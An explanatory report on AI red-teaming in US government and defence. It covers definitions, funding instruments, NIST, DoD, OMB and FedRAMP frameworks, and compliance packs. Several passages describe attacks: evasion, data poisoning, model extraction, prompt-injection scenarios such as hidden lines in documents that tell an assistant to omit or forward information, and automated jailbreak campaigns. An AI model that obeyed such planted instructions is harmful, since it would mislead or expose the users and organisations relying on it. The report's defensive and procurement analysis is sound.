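# AI red-teaming in US government and defence: compliance frameworks, funding programmes and procurement

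## What AI red-teaming is and how the US government pays for it

AI red-teaming is an authorised, structured attempt to make an AI system fail, using the methods an adversary would use. The term comes from the military and computer security, where a red team plays the attacker and a blue team defends. US government bodies use it to test chatbots that answer office workers' questions and image classifiers inside drones. They pay for research into new attacks, fund small firms that build testing tools, and buy tests of particular systems. The Department of Defense (DoD), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, handles much of this spending.

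The vocabulary of AI red-teaming comes mostly from civilian agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests advanced models in cooperation with their developers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps federal agencies and infrastructure operators secure their systems.

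On the military side, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays universities and companies for high-risk research. AFWERX, the innovation arm of the Department of the Air Force, brings start-ups and other small firms into Air Force and Space Force work, largely through small-business awards. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) looks for commercial products that could meet a military need and pays for prototypes. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) promotes the use of data and AI across the Department of Defense (DoD) and develops tools and test methods that the services can share.

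### Definitions that do not quite agree

NIST's glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation. The wording comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the definition stayed in the glossary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, gives a longer definition, which adds that the testers often use adversarial methods and that the flaws include unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse.

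*AI Red Teaming*, a post by Spring and Bawa for CISA, defines the practice as third-party evaluation of safety and security, which is narrower in one respect because it would exclude a developer's own staff. The Chief Digital and AI Office's lexicon calls it an "evolving term" that can refer to any of several exercises for finding vulnerabilities or bugs. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future international standard, says that some common uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with one another and with usage in other fields.

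A buyer who asks for "red-teaming" has not settled whether the tester must be an outsider or must think like an attacker. In the older cybersecurity sense, which DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) repeats from NIST, a red team is a group authorised and organised to imitate a potential adversary. Its purpose is to show defenders what a successful attack would do and which defences hold. This stricter sense is more useful because it distinguishes red-teaming from other testing.

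Red-teaming is one of a family of checks that US agencies call TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). NIST's outline uses "evaluation" as the umbrella term for any documented determination of how far a system meets a set of criteria. Testing is one method of evaluation, a strictly specified and repeatable procedure that measures a defined characteristic. Verification checks that a system meets the specification its builders worked to, and validation checks that it suits the use its owner has in mind. A summarising tool could meet every term of its contract, and so pass verification, but fail validation because analysts needed source references that the contract did not mention. These definitions are provisional. NIST was taking comments on a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), until 6 October 2026, and its list of questions began with the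 meanings of the four terms.

Three neighbouring activities are easy to confuse with red-teaming:

- A benchmark evaluation runs a fixed set of inputs through a model and produces a score that a buyer can compare with other models' scores. Some benchmarks consist of attacks: Vassilev and colleagues list HarmBench, which measures how easily users can talk a model out of its restrictions.
- Penetration testing is the attempt to break into computers, networks and accounts. A penetration tester who steals the server administrator's password has succeeded without touching the model, whereas a red-teamer may make the model misbehave through its ordinary input box while every server is fully patched. A thorough exercise may well include both, and CISA's partners have begun asking it for penetration tests of language models.
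- An audit compares records and safeguards with a written standard. The auditor may accept a red team's report as evidence but need not attack anything.

AI assurance is the evidence that an AI system is fit for a stated use, and the work of producing that evidence. MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a policy memo from a non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, similarly defines it as a process that continues throughout a system's life and gives justified confidence that the system will work at acceptable risk. Red-teaming supplies some of that confidence, as do accuracy tests, user trials and documentation.

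Spring and Bawa argue that AI testing is a branch of software testing and that agencies should not build a separate system for it. Ordinary software can also be deadly and unpredictable. A timing flaw in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine led to several deaths in the 1980s, and in 2021 changing about one byte in a network message could give an attacker control of the web server NGINX. NIST's outline, however, describes a difference in method. Engineers usually manage complicated software by testing its parts and then the connections between them, but large AI models are hard to break down that way. NIST also considers it generally impossible to prove formally how these models will behave. The two positions are partly compatible, because an agency can run AI tests through its existing software-testing office and contracts, as CISA would like, provided that office has people who know how AI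 systems are attacked.

### The main attacks

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained model so that it gives the wrong answer. For example, a pattern on a launcher's roof could lead a drone's classifier to label it a bus, or a person could wear a mask to fool an online identity check. The identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks it ran for state workforce agencies in the second half of 2020. The methods can be crude. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues summarise, researchers found 100 evasive samples among a commercial phishing detector's uncertain cases, and the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing the optimal change.

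Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the examples from which a model learns. An adversary might plant mislabelled photographs of its own vehicles in public image collections, hoping a contractor will train a target-recognition model on them. Attackers can also poison a spam filter that keeps learning from incoming mail. Around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its filter in this way.

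Model theft, which NIST calls model extraction, means querying a system many times and using the answers to build a copy that behaves much like it. Attackers can then practise on the copy before attacking the original. An adversary with a captured drone, for example, could rehearse camouflage against a copy of its classifier. Researchers used a similar method against ProofPoint's email protection, training a copy and using what they learned from it to get past the real system.

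Prompt injection works because language models take in instructions and data through the same channel. The attacker puts commands in text that the model will process. A foreign web page might contain a hidden line telling an intelligence assistant to leave a certain port out of its summary, and an email might contain instructions for an office assistant to forward a user's correspondence to a stranger. The attack is more dangerous against agents, which are systems that let a model use other software, because a hijacked agent can run code or send files outside the organisation.

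How much the testers know in advance affects what their findings mean. In a white-box test, they have full knowledge of the system, including its design and training data, so they can look for the worst that a very well-informed enemy could do. In a black-box test, they have little more access than an ordinary user. A failed black-box attack is therefore weak evidence of safety if the model's parameters might leak.

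A failed white-box attack does not prove that a system is secure. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. They still see value in attacking systems before deployment, because this can close many routes of attack and make the remaining ones too hard for some attackers. But they advise organisations that trust models with high-stakes work to consider measures beyond adversarial testing.

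### Three cases

Suppose a contractor uses a script to feed a fixed list of 500 hostile prompts to a chatbot. This might pass as red-teaming under NIST's short definition, since it is structured and looks for flaws. Under the stricter sense it is a benchmark made of attacks rather than red-teaming, because nobody plays the adversary while the script runs. Vassilev and colleagues describe how Tramèr and co-authors circumvented 13 existing defences by designing attacks to suit them. A system that withstands every familiar attack can still fail against the first one designed for it, and a fixed list contains only familiar attacks. The developer may also have trained the chatbot on the list.

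In a pilot called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), NIST (2025) distinguished "model testing", which used pre-defined prompts, from "red teaming", in which human testers tried to break an application's rules. On a ten-point scale where higher means riskier, a travel planner scored 0.72 in model testing and 2.88 in red teaming, and an application that was supposed to avoid television spoilers scored 2.29 and 3.55. A meal planner scored higher in model testing (6.30) than in red teaming (3.39). Each set of pre-defined prompts contained only three to eight, mostly innocent ones about hamburgers or public transport. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to how 500 hostile prompts would perform, though it does suggest that one method cannot replace the other.

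Running a fixed list of prompts after every update still shows an agency whether old vulnerabilities have returned. A script that rewrites its prompts based on the chatbot's answers does count as red-teaming, because it adapts as an attacker would. NIST's insistence on human testers in the pilot looks too narrow, since what matters is whether the attack responds to the target.

A team that puts altered markings on a vehicle to fool a drone's camera is red-teaming if the drone's owner has authorised the exercise and the team works to a plan. This is an evasion attack on a whole system, because the markings have to work through a real lens at changing angles and distances, and perhaps get past a human operator as well. It is not a penetration test, because nobody breaks into a computer. Checking whether mud on the vehicle confused the camera, with no enemy in mind, would be ordinary robustness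 testing. DARPA notes that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories where they controlled the data and could see inside the model, and that it is unclear how well those attacks would work in the field. Its SABER research programme therefore aims to test ground and aerial vehicles in battlefield settings.

Official definitions disagree on whether a developer that attacks its own model before release is red-teaming. Under NIST's short definition, red-teaming is expected to involve the developer's collaboration but need not involve an outsider, whereas CISA's definition requires a third party. NIST's use of the term is more convincing, because an engineer who spends a week trying to extract confidential data from a model is doing the same work whoever pays her salary, though measuring the model's accuracy would not be red-teaming on any strict reading. CISA's requirement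 still addresses a real concern for buyers, because the developer decides what to attack, when to stop and which findings to disclose. MITRE accordingly wants independent parties to red-team high-risk systems before executive-branch agencies acquire them. In-house work can therefore count as red-teaming, but buyers should give it less weight as evidence than independent work.

### The payment instruments

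Under federal law, an agency uses a procurement contract to buy something for its own benefit or use, and a grant to support work that serves a public purpose when the agency does not expect to be closely involved. A university group that studies why image classifiers fail might do so on a grant. A firm that attacks a particular Army chatbot and hands over its findings would normally work under a procurement contract that sets the price, the date and what the firm must deliver.

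An other transaction is a binding agreement that is neither of these and falls outside most federal procurement rules. The parties have more freedom to negotiate terms such as intellectual property and accounting, which appeals to companies that have never sold to the government. DoD often uses these agreements for prototypes. If DoD awarded the prototype agreement competitively and the project succeeds, it can move to production with the same firm without a second competition.

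Broad agency announcements and commercial solutions openings are ways of inviting proposals, though people often speak of them as kinds of funding. In a broad agency announcement, an agency publishes a research problem and accepts very different ideas for solving it, whereas an ordinary tender compares bids for the same item. DARPA used one to seek proposals for SABER. The resulting award can be a contract, a grant or an other transaction, depending on the announcement. A commercial solutions opening is similar, but seeks innovative commercial products and services. DIU typically posts a short statement of a military problem, companies reply with a brief pitch, and DIU negotiates a prototype agreement, usually an other transaction, with those it selects.

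The Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) and Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR) programmes reserve part of federal research spending for small firms. STTR requires the firm to partner with a research institution, such as a university. Both programmes fund a feasibility study and then a prototype, but firms have to find money outside the programmes for any further stage.

An agency that offers a prize pays only whoever achieves the result. DARPA offered one million dollars for a driverless desert race in 2004, but no vehicle finished and the agency kept the money. Prizes suit problems where success is easy to recognise, but they are a poor way to buy a careful examination of one system, because competitors pay for their own attempts and only the winners recover that cost.

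DoD's SBIR awards are usually contracts, though companies often announce that they have "won a grant" from the Air Force when they receive one. The National Institutes of Health make most of their SBIR awards as grants, which may explain the wording. Under a DoD contract, the firm must deliver specified work, often a report or a working prototype, and follow procurement rules that can include requirements for accounting and for protecting military information. DoD can terminate the contract if the firm fails to deliver. Federal spending data list contracts separately from grants, so anyone who searches only the grant records will miss nearly all of DoD's small-business funding.

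The word "grant" can mislead, but so can "contract", which sounds like a sale. Under a first-stage SBIR contract, the Air Force has typically bought a feasibility study. It has not approved the firm's testing tool or agreed to buy it, and it may never have run it on its own systems.

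## Compliance frameworks for AI systems used by government

Before the Air Force can run a small firm's testing tool on its own network, one of its officials has to sign an authorization to operate. The AI system under test needs one too. Companies and agencies tend to call everything behind that signature "compliance", but the word covers four different things:

- A voluntary risk framework is a method for working out what could go wrong with a system and deciding what to do about it. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its Generative AI Profile belong here. They bind nobody unless a contract or an agency's own policy adopts them.
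- A catalogue of controls is a list of specific safeguards, each of which an assessor can check. The main one is NIST's Special Publication 800-53. Federal agencies have to choose controls from it, and DoD does so through a companion document for national security systems, CNSSI 1253.
- An authorization is one official's written decision to accept the risk of running one system in one setting. It binds the system's owner, who may have to meet conditions to keep it.
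- A certification is a finding that a product or company meets a published standard, and many buyers can rely on the same finding. FedRAMP certifies cloud services that handle federal data. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) concerns the networks on which contractors keep DoD information.

Some documents fall outside these classes. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies on the president's behalf, issues memoranda that bind agencies directly. The *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) advises system owners on choosing controls before they seek an authorization. Lists of attacks, such as MITRE ATLAS, are not binding.

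Two of NIST's frameworks have almost the same name. When military security staff say "the RMF", they usually mean the Risk Management Framework in NIST Special Publication 800-37. DoD requires its steps, which lead to an authorization. The AI RMF is a separate, voluntary document. A vendor that advertises "RMF compliance" could mean either, and because NIST does not certify anyone against the AI RMF, vendors judge their own compliance with it.

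The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, requires agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, and agencies need not rewrite older rules or contracts. Anyone looking for current requirements has to search for both terms.

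### NIST's AI framework and its companions

NIST published version 1.0 of the AI RMF in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The framework has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation decides who is responsible for AI risks and how much risk it will tolerate. Under Map, it describes the system, the setting and the people a failure could harm. Under Measure, it tests and tracks the risks identified under Map, and under Manage, it decides which of them to treat first and how to respond when something goes wrong. NIST divides each function into subcategories, which describe outcomes but don't prescribe how to achieve them.

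An organisation that follows Measure 2.7, the subcategory on security, evaluates and documents the system's security and resilience, meaning its ability to withstand an attack and recover from one. NIST sets no pass mark or minimum number of test attacks. In the framework's online playbook, it suggests red-team exercises as one way to carry out the evaluation.

Several neighbouring subcategories affect how useful a security test is. Measure 2.1 calls for documenting test sets, metrics and tools, which lets others repeat the test. Measure 2.6 covers safety, including whether the system can fail safely, and Measure 2.10 covers privacy. Measure 1.3 calls for involving independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, so a company could follow the framework without ever letting an outsider attack its product.

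The Generative AI Profile, which NIST published in July 2024 as AI 600-1, applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists twelve risks, including information security and the confident invention of facts, and suggests but does not require actions for each. The Profile is much more specific about attacks than the framework. Under Measure 2.7, for example, it suggests red-teaming a system against prompt injection, data poisoning and model extraction. NIST also cautions that the quality of red-teaming results depends on the team's expertise, and that an organisation should analyse the results further before basing decisions on them.

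NIST's attack catalogue, AI 100-2 (Vassilev et al.), is useful for compliance mainly because it helps make a test plan precise. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of the model's life at which they happen. An assessor learns very little from "We tested for prompt injection", but another team could check the claim "We tested for prompt injection through retrieved documents, by an attacker who can write to a shared folder but cannot see the model".

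NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework*. It attributes part of the revision to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These topics have little to do with attacks on AI systems, so the security subcategories may remain largely intact. Until NIST finishes, contracts and vendors cite version 1.0. On the framework's web page, NIST also announces an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

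NIST released a preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile and held a workshop on it in January 2026. The profile adds priorities for AI to the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's general guide to managing cyber risk. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, told clients that the profile replaces no existing framework but could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. That forecast concerns a draft, but it is plausible because a contracting officer or court that needs a standard is likely to use whatever NIST has published.

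### Controls and the unfinished AI overlays

Controls are much more concrete. SP 800-53 contains more than a thousand of them, counting the optional enhancements. Under AC-3, for example, a system must enforce the permissions its owner has approved. Under CA-8, the organisation carries out penetration tests on systems it chooses, at a frequency it sets. An enhancement, CA-8(2), adds red-team exercises.

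NIST wrote these controls for information systems in general. An assessor can apply CA-8 to a language model, but the control doesn't specify what a competent attack on a model involves. One assessor might expect weeks of adaptive prompt injection, while another might accept a scan of the server the model runs on.

NIST is trying to close this gap with overlays. An overlay is a selection of existing controls adapted to one type of system, so that agencies do not each have to make their own. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists five proposed use cases: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and controls for developers. The project was called COSAiS until 20 October 2026.

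The project has moved slowly. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for one overlay, on predictive AI, in January 2026. NIST (2026) plans to incorporate that outline into two formal reports. The project page lists no public draft of any overlay, and no outline for generative assistants, the products that most office workers will encounter. A vendor cannot yet comply with the overlays, and an agency that buys a chatbot today has to adapt the general catalogue itself or use someone else's adaptation.

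### DoD's tailoring guide, stage by stage

DoD Instruction 8510.01 adapts the process in SP 800-37 for DoD and requires every DoD system to have a valid authorization before it starts operating. After preparing, the system's owner categorises the system by the harm a breach could do, then selects and implements controls. An assessor checks the controls, and an authorizing official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The owner then monitors the system for as long as it runs.

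The tailoring guide shows how to follow these steps when the system contains AI. It is advisory, and DoD's components may manage the risk in their own way as long as they obey the binding policies it cites. DoD issued the first version in July 2024 and the second a year later. The second version's main addition was a set of controls for assessing models. In September 2025 DoD announced a new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, with five phases and more automation, but the guide predates it and follows the older steps.

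Much of the guide depends on a division between the model and its infrastructure layer, meaning the computers, storage, network and services that host it. The infrastructure layer needs an authorization to operate, but the model does not. Security staff put the model through a shorter procedure, Assess Only, and add the results to the host's authorization package. This is reasonable because model weights can do nothing until a machine runs them. The division also lets a team add a model to an approved system, usually without a new authorization. The authorizing official decides whether the risk has changed enough to need one.

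Before anyone buys or builds the system, its owner categorises it by the information it will handle and how badly a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would hurt the mission. The team also drafts a data security plan. DoD recommends revisiting the category later, because the system's outputs may be more sensitive than the owner expected. For example, a tool that combines a hundred harmless supply reports might reveal where a unit is about to deploy.

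During design and purchase, the main concern is the supply chain, which can introduce poisoned training data, compromised hardware, or a commercial product with a hidden flaw. DoD tells buyers to put security standards into contracts and to obtain records of where data came from. In its view, using trustworthy suppliers deals with most of these threats, but the system still needs testing in a realistic contested environment, so adversarial testing begins at this stage.

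Development must take place in an authorized environment. The team supplies a list of the model's software components, reviews code, checks that nobody has tampered with files, and scans for known vulnerabilities. If a scan turns up a high or critical finding, administrators fix the infrastructure and the data scientists then retest the model, in case the fix has broken it. If they cannot fix the problem before deployment, the official can refuse authorization, or accept the risk and record it in a plan of action and milestones, which lists open weaknesses and how the owner will deal with them.

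The route to deployment depends on the system that hosts the model. Servers on a base and weapon systems both go through the ordinary authorization process, but weapon systems must also satisfy DoD's policy on autonomous weapons. Commercial clouds have their own security requirements. A small device in the field may itself have gone through Assess Only, in which case the evidence about the model is added to the package that covers the device.

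Once the system is in service, the owner monitors it, reviews its controls at least once a year, and scans again whenever the team adds a model. DoD wants operators to watch for behaviour that departs from training, junk data meant to influence outputs, and queries designed to make monitoring expensive. When retiring the system, the team has to dispose of the model's weights, data and test results as well as the hardware.

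The guide's tables of controls include little adversarial testing. DoD lists penetration testing (CA-8) as a priority for both the infrastructure and the model during development, but the tables for deployment and monitoring list vulnerability scanning instead. The red-team enhancement, CA-8(2), appears in none of the tables. Vulnerability scanners are good at finding an outdated software library with a published flaw, but they will not normally discover that an AI assistant obeys instructions hidden in a spreadsheet.

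The tables of threats have a similar weakness. DoD lists 23 threats to deployed systems, including evasion, model extraction, injection attacks and "cost harvesting", in which an attacker runs up the owner's bill. It gives one general mitigation for all 23, covering configuration, identification, encryption, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. A long list of controls follows, but DoD does not link individual controls to individual threats, so an official cannot tell from the tables which controls are meant to stop prompt injection.

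A security control assessor reviews a package of documents before it goes to the authorizing official, who can authorize the system, authorize it with conditions, or refuse. The package contains the security plan, including any departures from the standard controls, and the plan for dealing with open weaknesses. It should also contain the model's acquisition source, training background, scan results and cybersecurity test results. Once training is finished, DoD wants the package to include the results of test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Authorizing officials are not responsible for the model's performance, but DoD expects them to consider performance figures in their decisions.

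No rule sets how much evidence is enough. DoD concedes that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" and advises developers to ask the official early what they must establish at each checkpoint. The official can therefore demand a serious attack on the model or, if hurried, accept a package that contains only scans. DoD Instruction 5000.89, on test and evaluation, may close part of this gap because it provides for adversarial cybersecurity assessments in acquisition programmes, though these have traditionally concentrated on networks and platforms.

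### OMB's memoranda and FedRAMP

Civilian agencies also need authorizations to operate, under a long-standing OMB circular. Since April 2025 they have had to follow separate rules for AI, set out in OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum requires minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to benefits. The rules do not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, and the minimum practices do not apply to the intelligence agencies.

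An agency has to test high-impact AI before deploying it. The tests should reflect the outcomes the agency expects in the real world. If the agency cannot see the code, model or data, it can query the service and observe the answers, or give the vendor evaluation data and get the results back. It also has to write an impact assessment, have it reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system, and obtain a signature from the person who accepts the risk. After deployment, it must monitor performance and security.

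The testing paragraph does not mention adversaries. An agency that uses AI to rank disability claims could test the system on a thousand old claims, compare the rankings with its staff's decisions and accurately report that it had carried out pre-deployment testing. That test would not show whether an applicant could move up the queue by hiding a line of white text in a medical letter. The evidence is weaker still if the vendor runs the evaluation, for the same reasons that buyers find in-house red-teaming less persuasive.

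An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and, where the law allows, publish a summary. Small, short pilot programmes are exempt from the practices if the chief AI officer has certified them. Participants should be able to opt out where possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. An attacker can target a pilot as easily as a finished system, so the exemption makes most sense for pilots that don't use sensitive data.

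Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they followed the practices, and must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. The new memoranda depart less from the Biden administration's policy than their language suggests. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that they shared much with their predecessors, and an analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology told IAPP that agencies should refine their existing work instead of discarding it.

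A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing. It matters for testing because an agency can use the contract to secure the right to evaluate and monitor a product after buying it. Otherwise, the vendor's terms of service may forbid the attacks the agency wants to try. In December 2025 OMB added M-26-04, on the truthfulness and ideological neutrality of language models. It also leads agencies to ask vendors about model behaviour, but not about resistance to attack.

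Cloud services are also subject to FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which reviews a service once so that each agency can reuse the evidence. In May 2026 FedRAMP changed the name of its approval from "authorization" to "certification" and replaced its impact levels with classes A to D. The old name was easy to confuse with an agency's own decision to run a system. An agency still has to authorize its own use of a certified service.

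FedRAMP is partway through a larger change. Its *Propelling Change* (June 2026) opened the new "20x" route to cloud providers generally after a pilot. By early November, FedRAMP had granted the first full Class C certification on that route. According to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*, the new rules largely let providers define and justify their own security methods, and the older Revision 5 status will probably end by the end of 2028. An AI company could offer red-team results as part of its justification under such rules, but it could also rely on other evidence instead.

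FedRAMP mainly distinguishes AI services by giving some of them priority. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs the programme, announced that conversational AI services for routine use by federal workers would move to the front of the queue (GSA, 2025). To qualify, a service had to offer enterprise-grade features, show demand within government, and be able to meet the 20x pilot's requirements within two months. ChatGPT joined the list of prioritised services in September. FedRAMP gives these providers extra help, but they must meet the pilot's standard submission requirements, which concern the security of the cloud service.

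A FedRAMP certification is decent evidence that a provider protects the data on its servers, but only weak evidence of how its model handles a hostile prompt. FedRAMP acknowledged in the draft of its *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework*, which it later withdrew, that it did not certify the quality of a service's functions or its suitability for a particular agency. The Revision 5 baselines of 2023 included red-team exercises for moderate- and high-impact services, but a team can complete such an exercise without attacking the service's chatbot.

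### Catalogues of attacks

None of these rules tells a tester which attacks to try. For that, most people turn to two public catalogues.

MITRE maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems drawn from real incidents and from demonstrations by red teams and security groups. MITRE arranges the attacks by tactic (what the attacker wants at a given stage) and technique (how the attacker gets it). An entry might show that an attacker first gained access through a poisoned dataset and later extracted data through the model's ordinary interface. This arrangement suits a red team that is planning a whole operation. DoD took the threats in its tailoring guide from ATLAS.

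The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community of software-security specialists, publishes a shorter list for developers, the Top 10 for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition lists prompt injection first. Other entries cover the disclosure of sensitive information, "excessive agency" (giving a model more permissions than its task needs) and weaknesses in embeddings, the numerical indexes that document-search tools use to find relevant passages.

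Neither catalogue binds anyone until a contract, a test plan or an official refers to it. Vendors often link their tests to both, which helps buyers see what kinds of attack a product covers but gives them little information about how thoroughly the vendor tested for each. A vendor can claim to have covered OWASP's first entry, prompt injection, whether it tried one such attack or ten thousand.

### A document-search assistant on a military network

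Suppose an Army logistics office wants an assistant that answers questions from maintenance manuals and supply reports. It runs a language model on its own server, on an unclassified military network. The assistant searches shared folders, and each user should see only the documents that he or she has permission to open. The main papers would be these:

| Paper | Contents | Role of red-team evidence |
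|---|---|---|
| Security categorisation | Harm if reports leak, change or become unavailable | None |
| Security plan | Chosen controls and reasons for any departures | Commits the office to attacks if it keeps CA-8 |
| Data security plan and privacy assessment | Sources, sensitivity and handling of documents | None |
| Agreements with connected systems | Terms for reaching document stores outside the system's boundary | None |
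| Test plan and TEVV results | Accuracy, reliability and security tests | Included if the plan provides for attacks |
| The model's Assess Only evidence | Origin, training background, components, scans and cybersecurity tests | The natural place for the red team's report |
| Control assessment | Whether each chosen control works | Supports the finding on CA-8 |
| Plan of action and milestones | Open weaknesses and how the office will deal with them | Lists what the red team found and nobody has fixed |
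| Monitoring strategy | What the office will watch and how often | Can schedule repeat attacks |
| Authorization decision | The official's acceptance of risk, with any conditions | Can make further testing a condition |

Only the penetration-testing control explicitly calls for attacks, and a lenient assessor might accept a test of the server. The office should therefore write the attacks it wants into the security plan. One tester could place a supply report in a shared folder with a hidden instruction to omit certain shortages from every answer. Another could log in as a junior clerk and try to make the assistant quote a file the clerk cannot open. The second attack would also produce evidence on AC-3, because it shows whether the system enforces permissions when a request passes through a model.

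If the office moved the assistant to a commercial cloud, it would also need evidence about the cloud. Under DoD's rules, a FedRAMP approval is enough for public information. Supply reports, however, would probably count as controlled unclassified information, for which the provider has to meet additional DoD controls. None of that evidence would cover the two attacks on the assistant.

OMB's memorandum could cover the assistant if it is a routine administrative tool, but not if it runs on a classified network or is critical to a military mission. Even if the memorandum applies, it requires testing only for high-impact uses. Helping a clerk find a form is not high-impact, but if mechanics began to rely on the assistant's answers when deciding whether a helicopter was safe to fly, the office would struggle to argue that the use was still low-impact.

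The red team might report that the clerk's attack failed but the hidden instruction worked in some attempts. The official could refuse authorization until the office fixed the problem, or authorize the assistant on condition that it searched only folders that only a few trusted staff could write to. Six months later, the office might want to install a newer model. It would have to repeat the Assess Only procedure but would probably not need a new authorization. Because the red team's report describes how the old model behaved, the office should at least rerun the attacks that worked and let the testers look for new ones.

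## How a compliance pack turns test results into compliance evidence

The logistics office could write its own attacks on its assistant, hire a red team, or buy a compliance pack, which runs ready-made attacks and produces a report arranged under a framework's headings. A pack has four parts. The test set is a collection of attacks, or of goals from which software generates attacks. The scoring rule determines whether an attack succeeded. The crosswalk links each test or finding to entries in a framework, such as NIST's Measure 2.7. The report template presents the results and these links in a document for assessors and executives.

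No public authority defines "compliance pack", and vendors use the term and its variants as they like. The testing firm djinn six, which sells through Amazon's cloud marketplace, offers a "compliance evidence pack" that it produces once and reuses for the EU AI Act, NIST's AI RMF and ISO 42001, an international standard on managing AI. LatticeFlow AI's *The AI Governance Platform to Control AI Risk* advertises more than 20 frameworks and more than 100 ready-to-run evaluations. A customer who receives reports on four frameworks may therefore have paid for only one round of tests.

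A control catalogue such as SP 800-53 contains no attacks, and an attack pack may lack the crosswalk that links its attacks to controls. CalypsoAI's *Agentic Signature Attack Packs* (2025) describes monthly collections of hostile prompts. A software agent looks for new attack techniques, tries prompts on real models and keeps the most effective ones.

A pack's report is one vendor's account of its own tests, not a certificate. HackerOne, which organises outside researchers to look for security flaws, tells its customers that linking findings to frameworks is not regulatory certification and does not guarantee compliance (Gautam, *Advancing AI Red Teaming*).

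### From a framework to a PDF

The public documentation of these tools is good evidence of the steps they follow, but not of how well they work. In Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, the user chooses a framework or a single subcategory, and the software selects the tests. According to Promptfoo's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, a user who chooses Measure 2.7 gets three kinds of test: requests for help with cybercrime, attempts to pass commands through the model to the server's operating system, and attempts to pass commands through the model to its database. Promptfoo combines these with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to bypass a model's restrictions.

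Dreadnode sells red-teaming software in which the user first chooses a target and a behaviour to test. In Dreadnode's *Run your first AI red-teaming campaign*, the target is Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and the tester asks it for a program to break passwords on a login page, supposedly for education. The software chooses a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which a language model writes prompts and uses the target's answers to refine the most promising ones. The software repeats the attack under five framings. A judge, also a language model, grades each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully the target complied.

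The software then attaches framework entries to each finding and computes coverage. A person can inspect the evidence and correct the judge's verdicts before exporting a PDF or spreadsheet. The customer chooses which compliance sections to export, so an assessor should ask for all of them.

### What the judge counts

Dreadnode gives this campaign a success rate of 80% because the model complied under four of the five framings. The fifth, which hid the request in a cipher, failed in all 70 trials. But Dreadnode's *Assessments* defines attack success rate as the fraction of trials that achieved the goal. The four successful framings took five trials in total, so by that definition the rate is at most 5 out of 75, or about 7%. An official who saw only one of these figures could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

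The judge's verdicts are debatable too. The tester asked for a way to break passwords on a login page, and the model supplied a keylogger, a program that records what someone types. The judge scored these answers 0.8 or 0.9. A keylogger can steal passwords, but a stricter judge might have considered the answers partial compliance.

Dreadnode's staff have published a larger case study on the same model. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) ran 674 attacks in about three hours and reported a success rate of roughly 85%. They also reported 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals, which would make the rate 62% even if partial jailbreaks count as successes. The 85% figure appears to include every answer that scored at least 0.3. There were 573 of these, or 85% of the attacks, and 152 of them scored below 0.5. The other 421 match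 the total of full and partial jailbreaks, so the 152 lower-scoring answers seem to have been counted as refusals in one table and as successful attacks in the headline rate.

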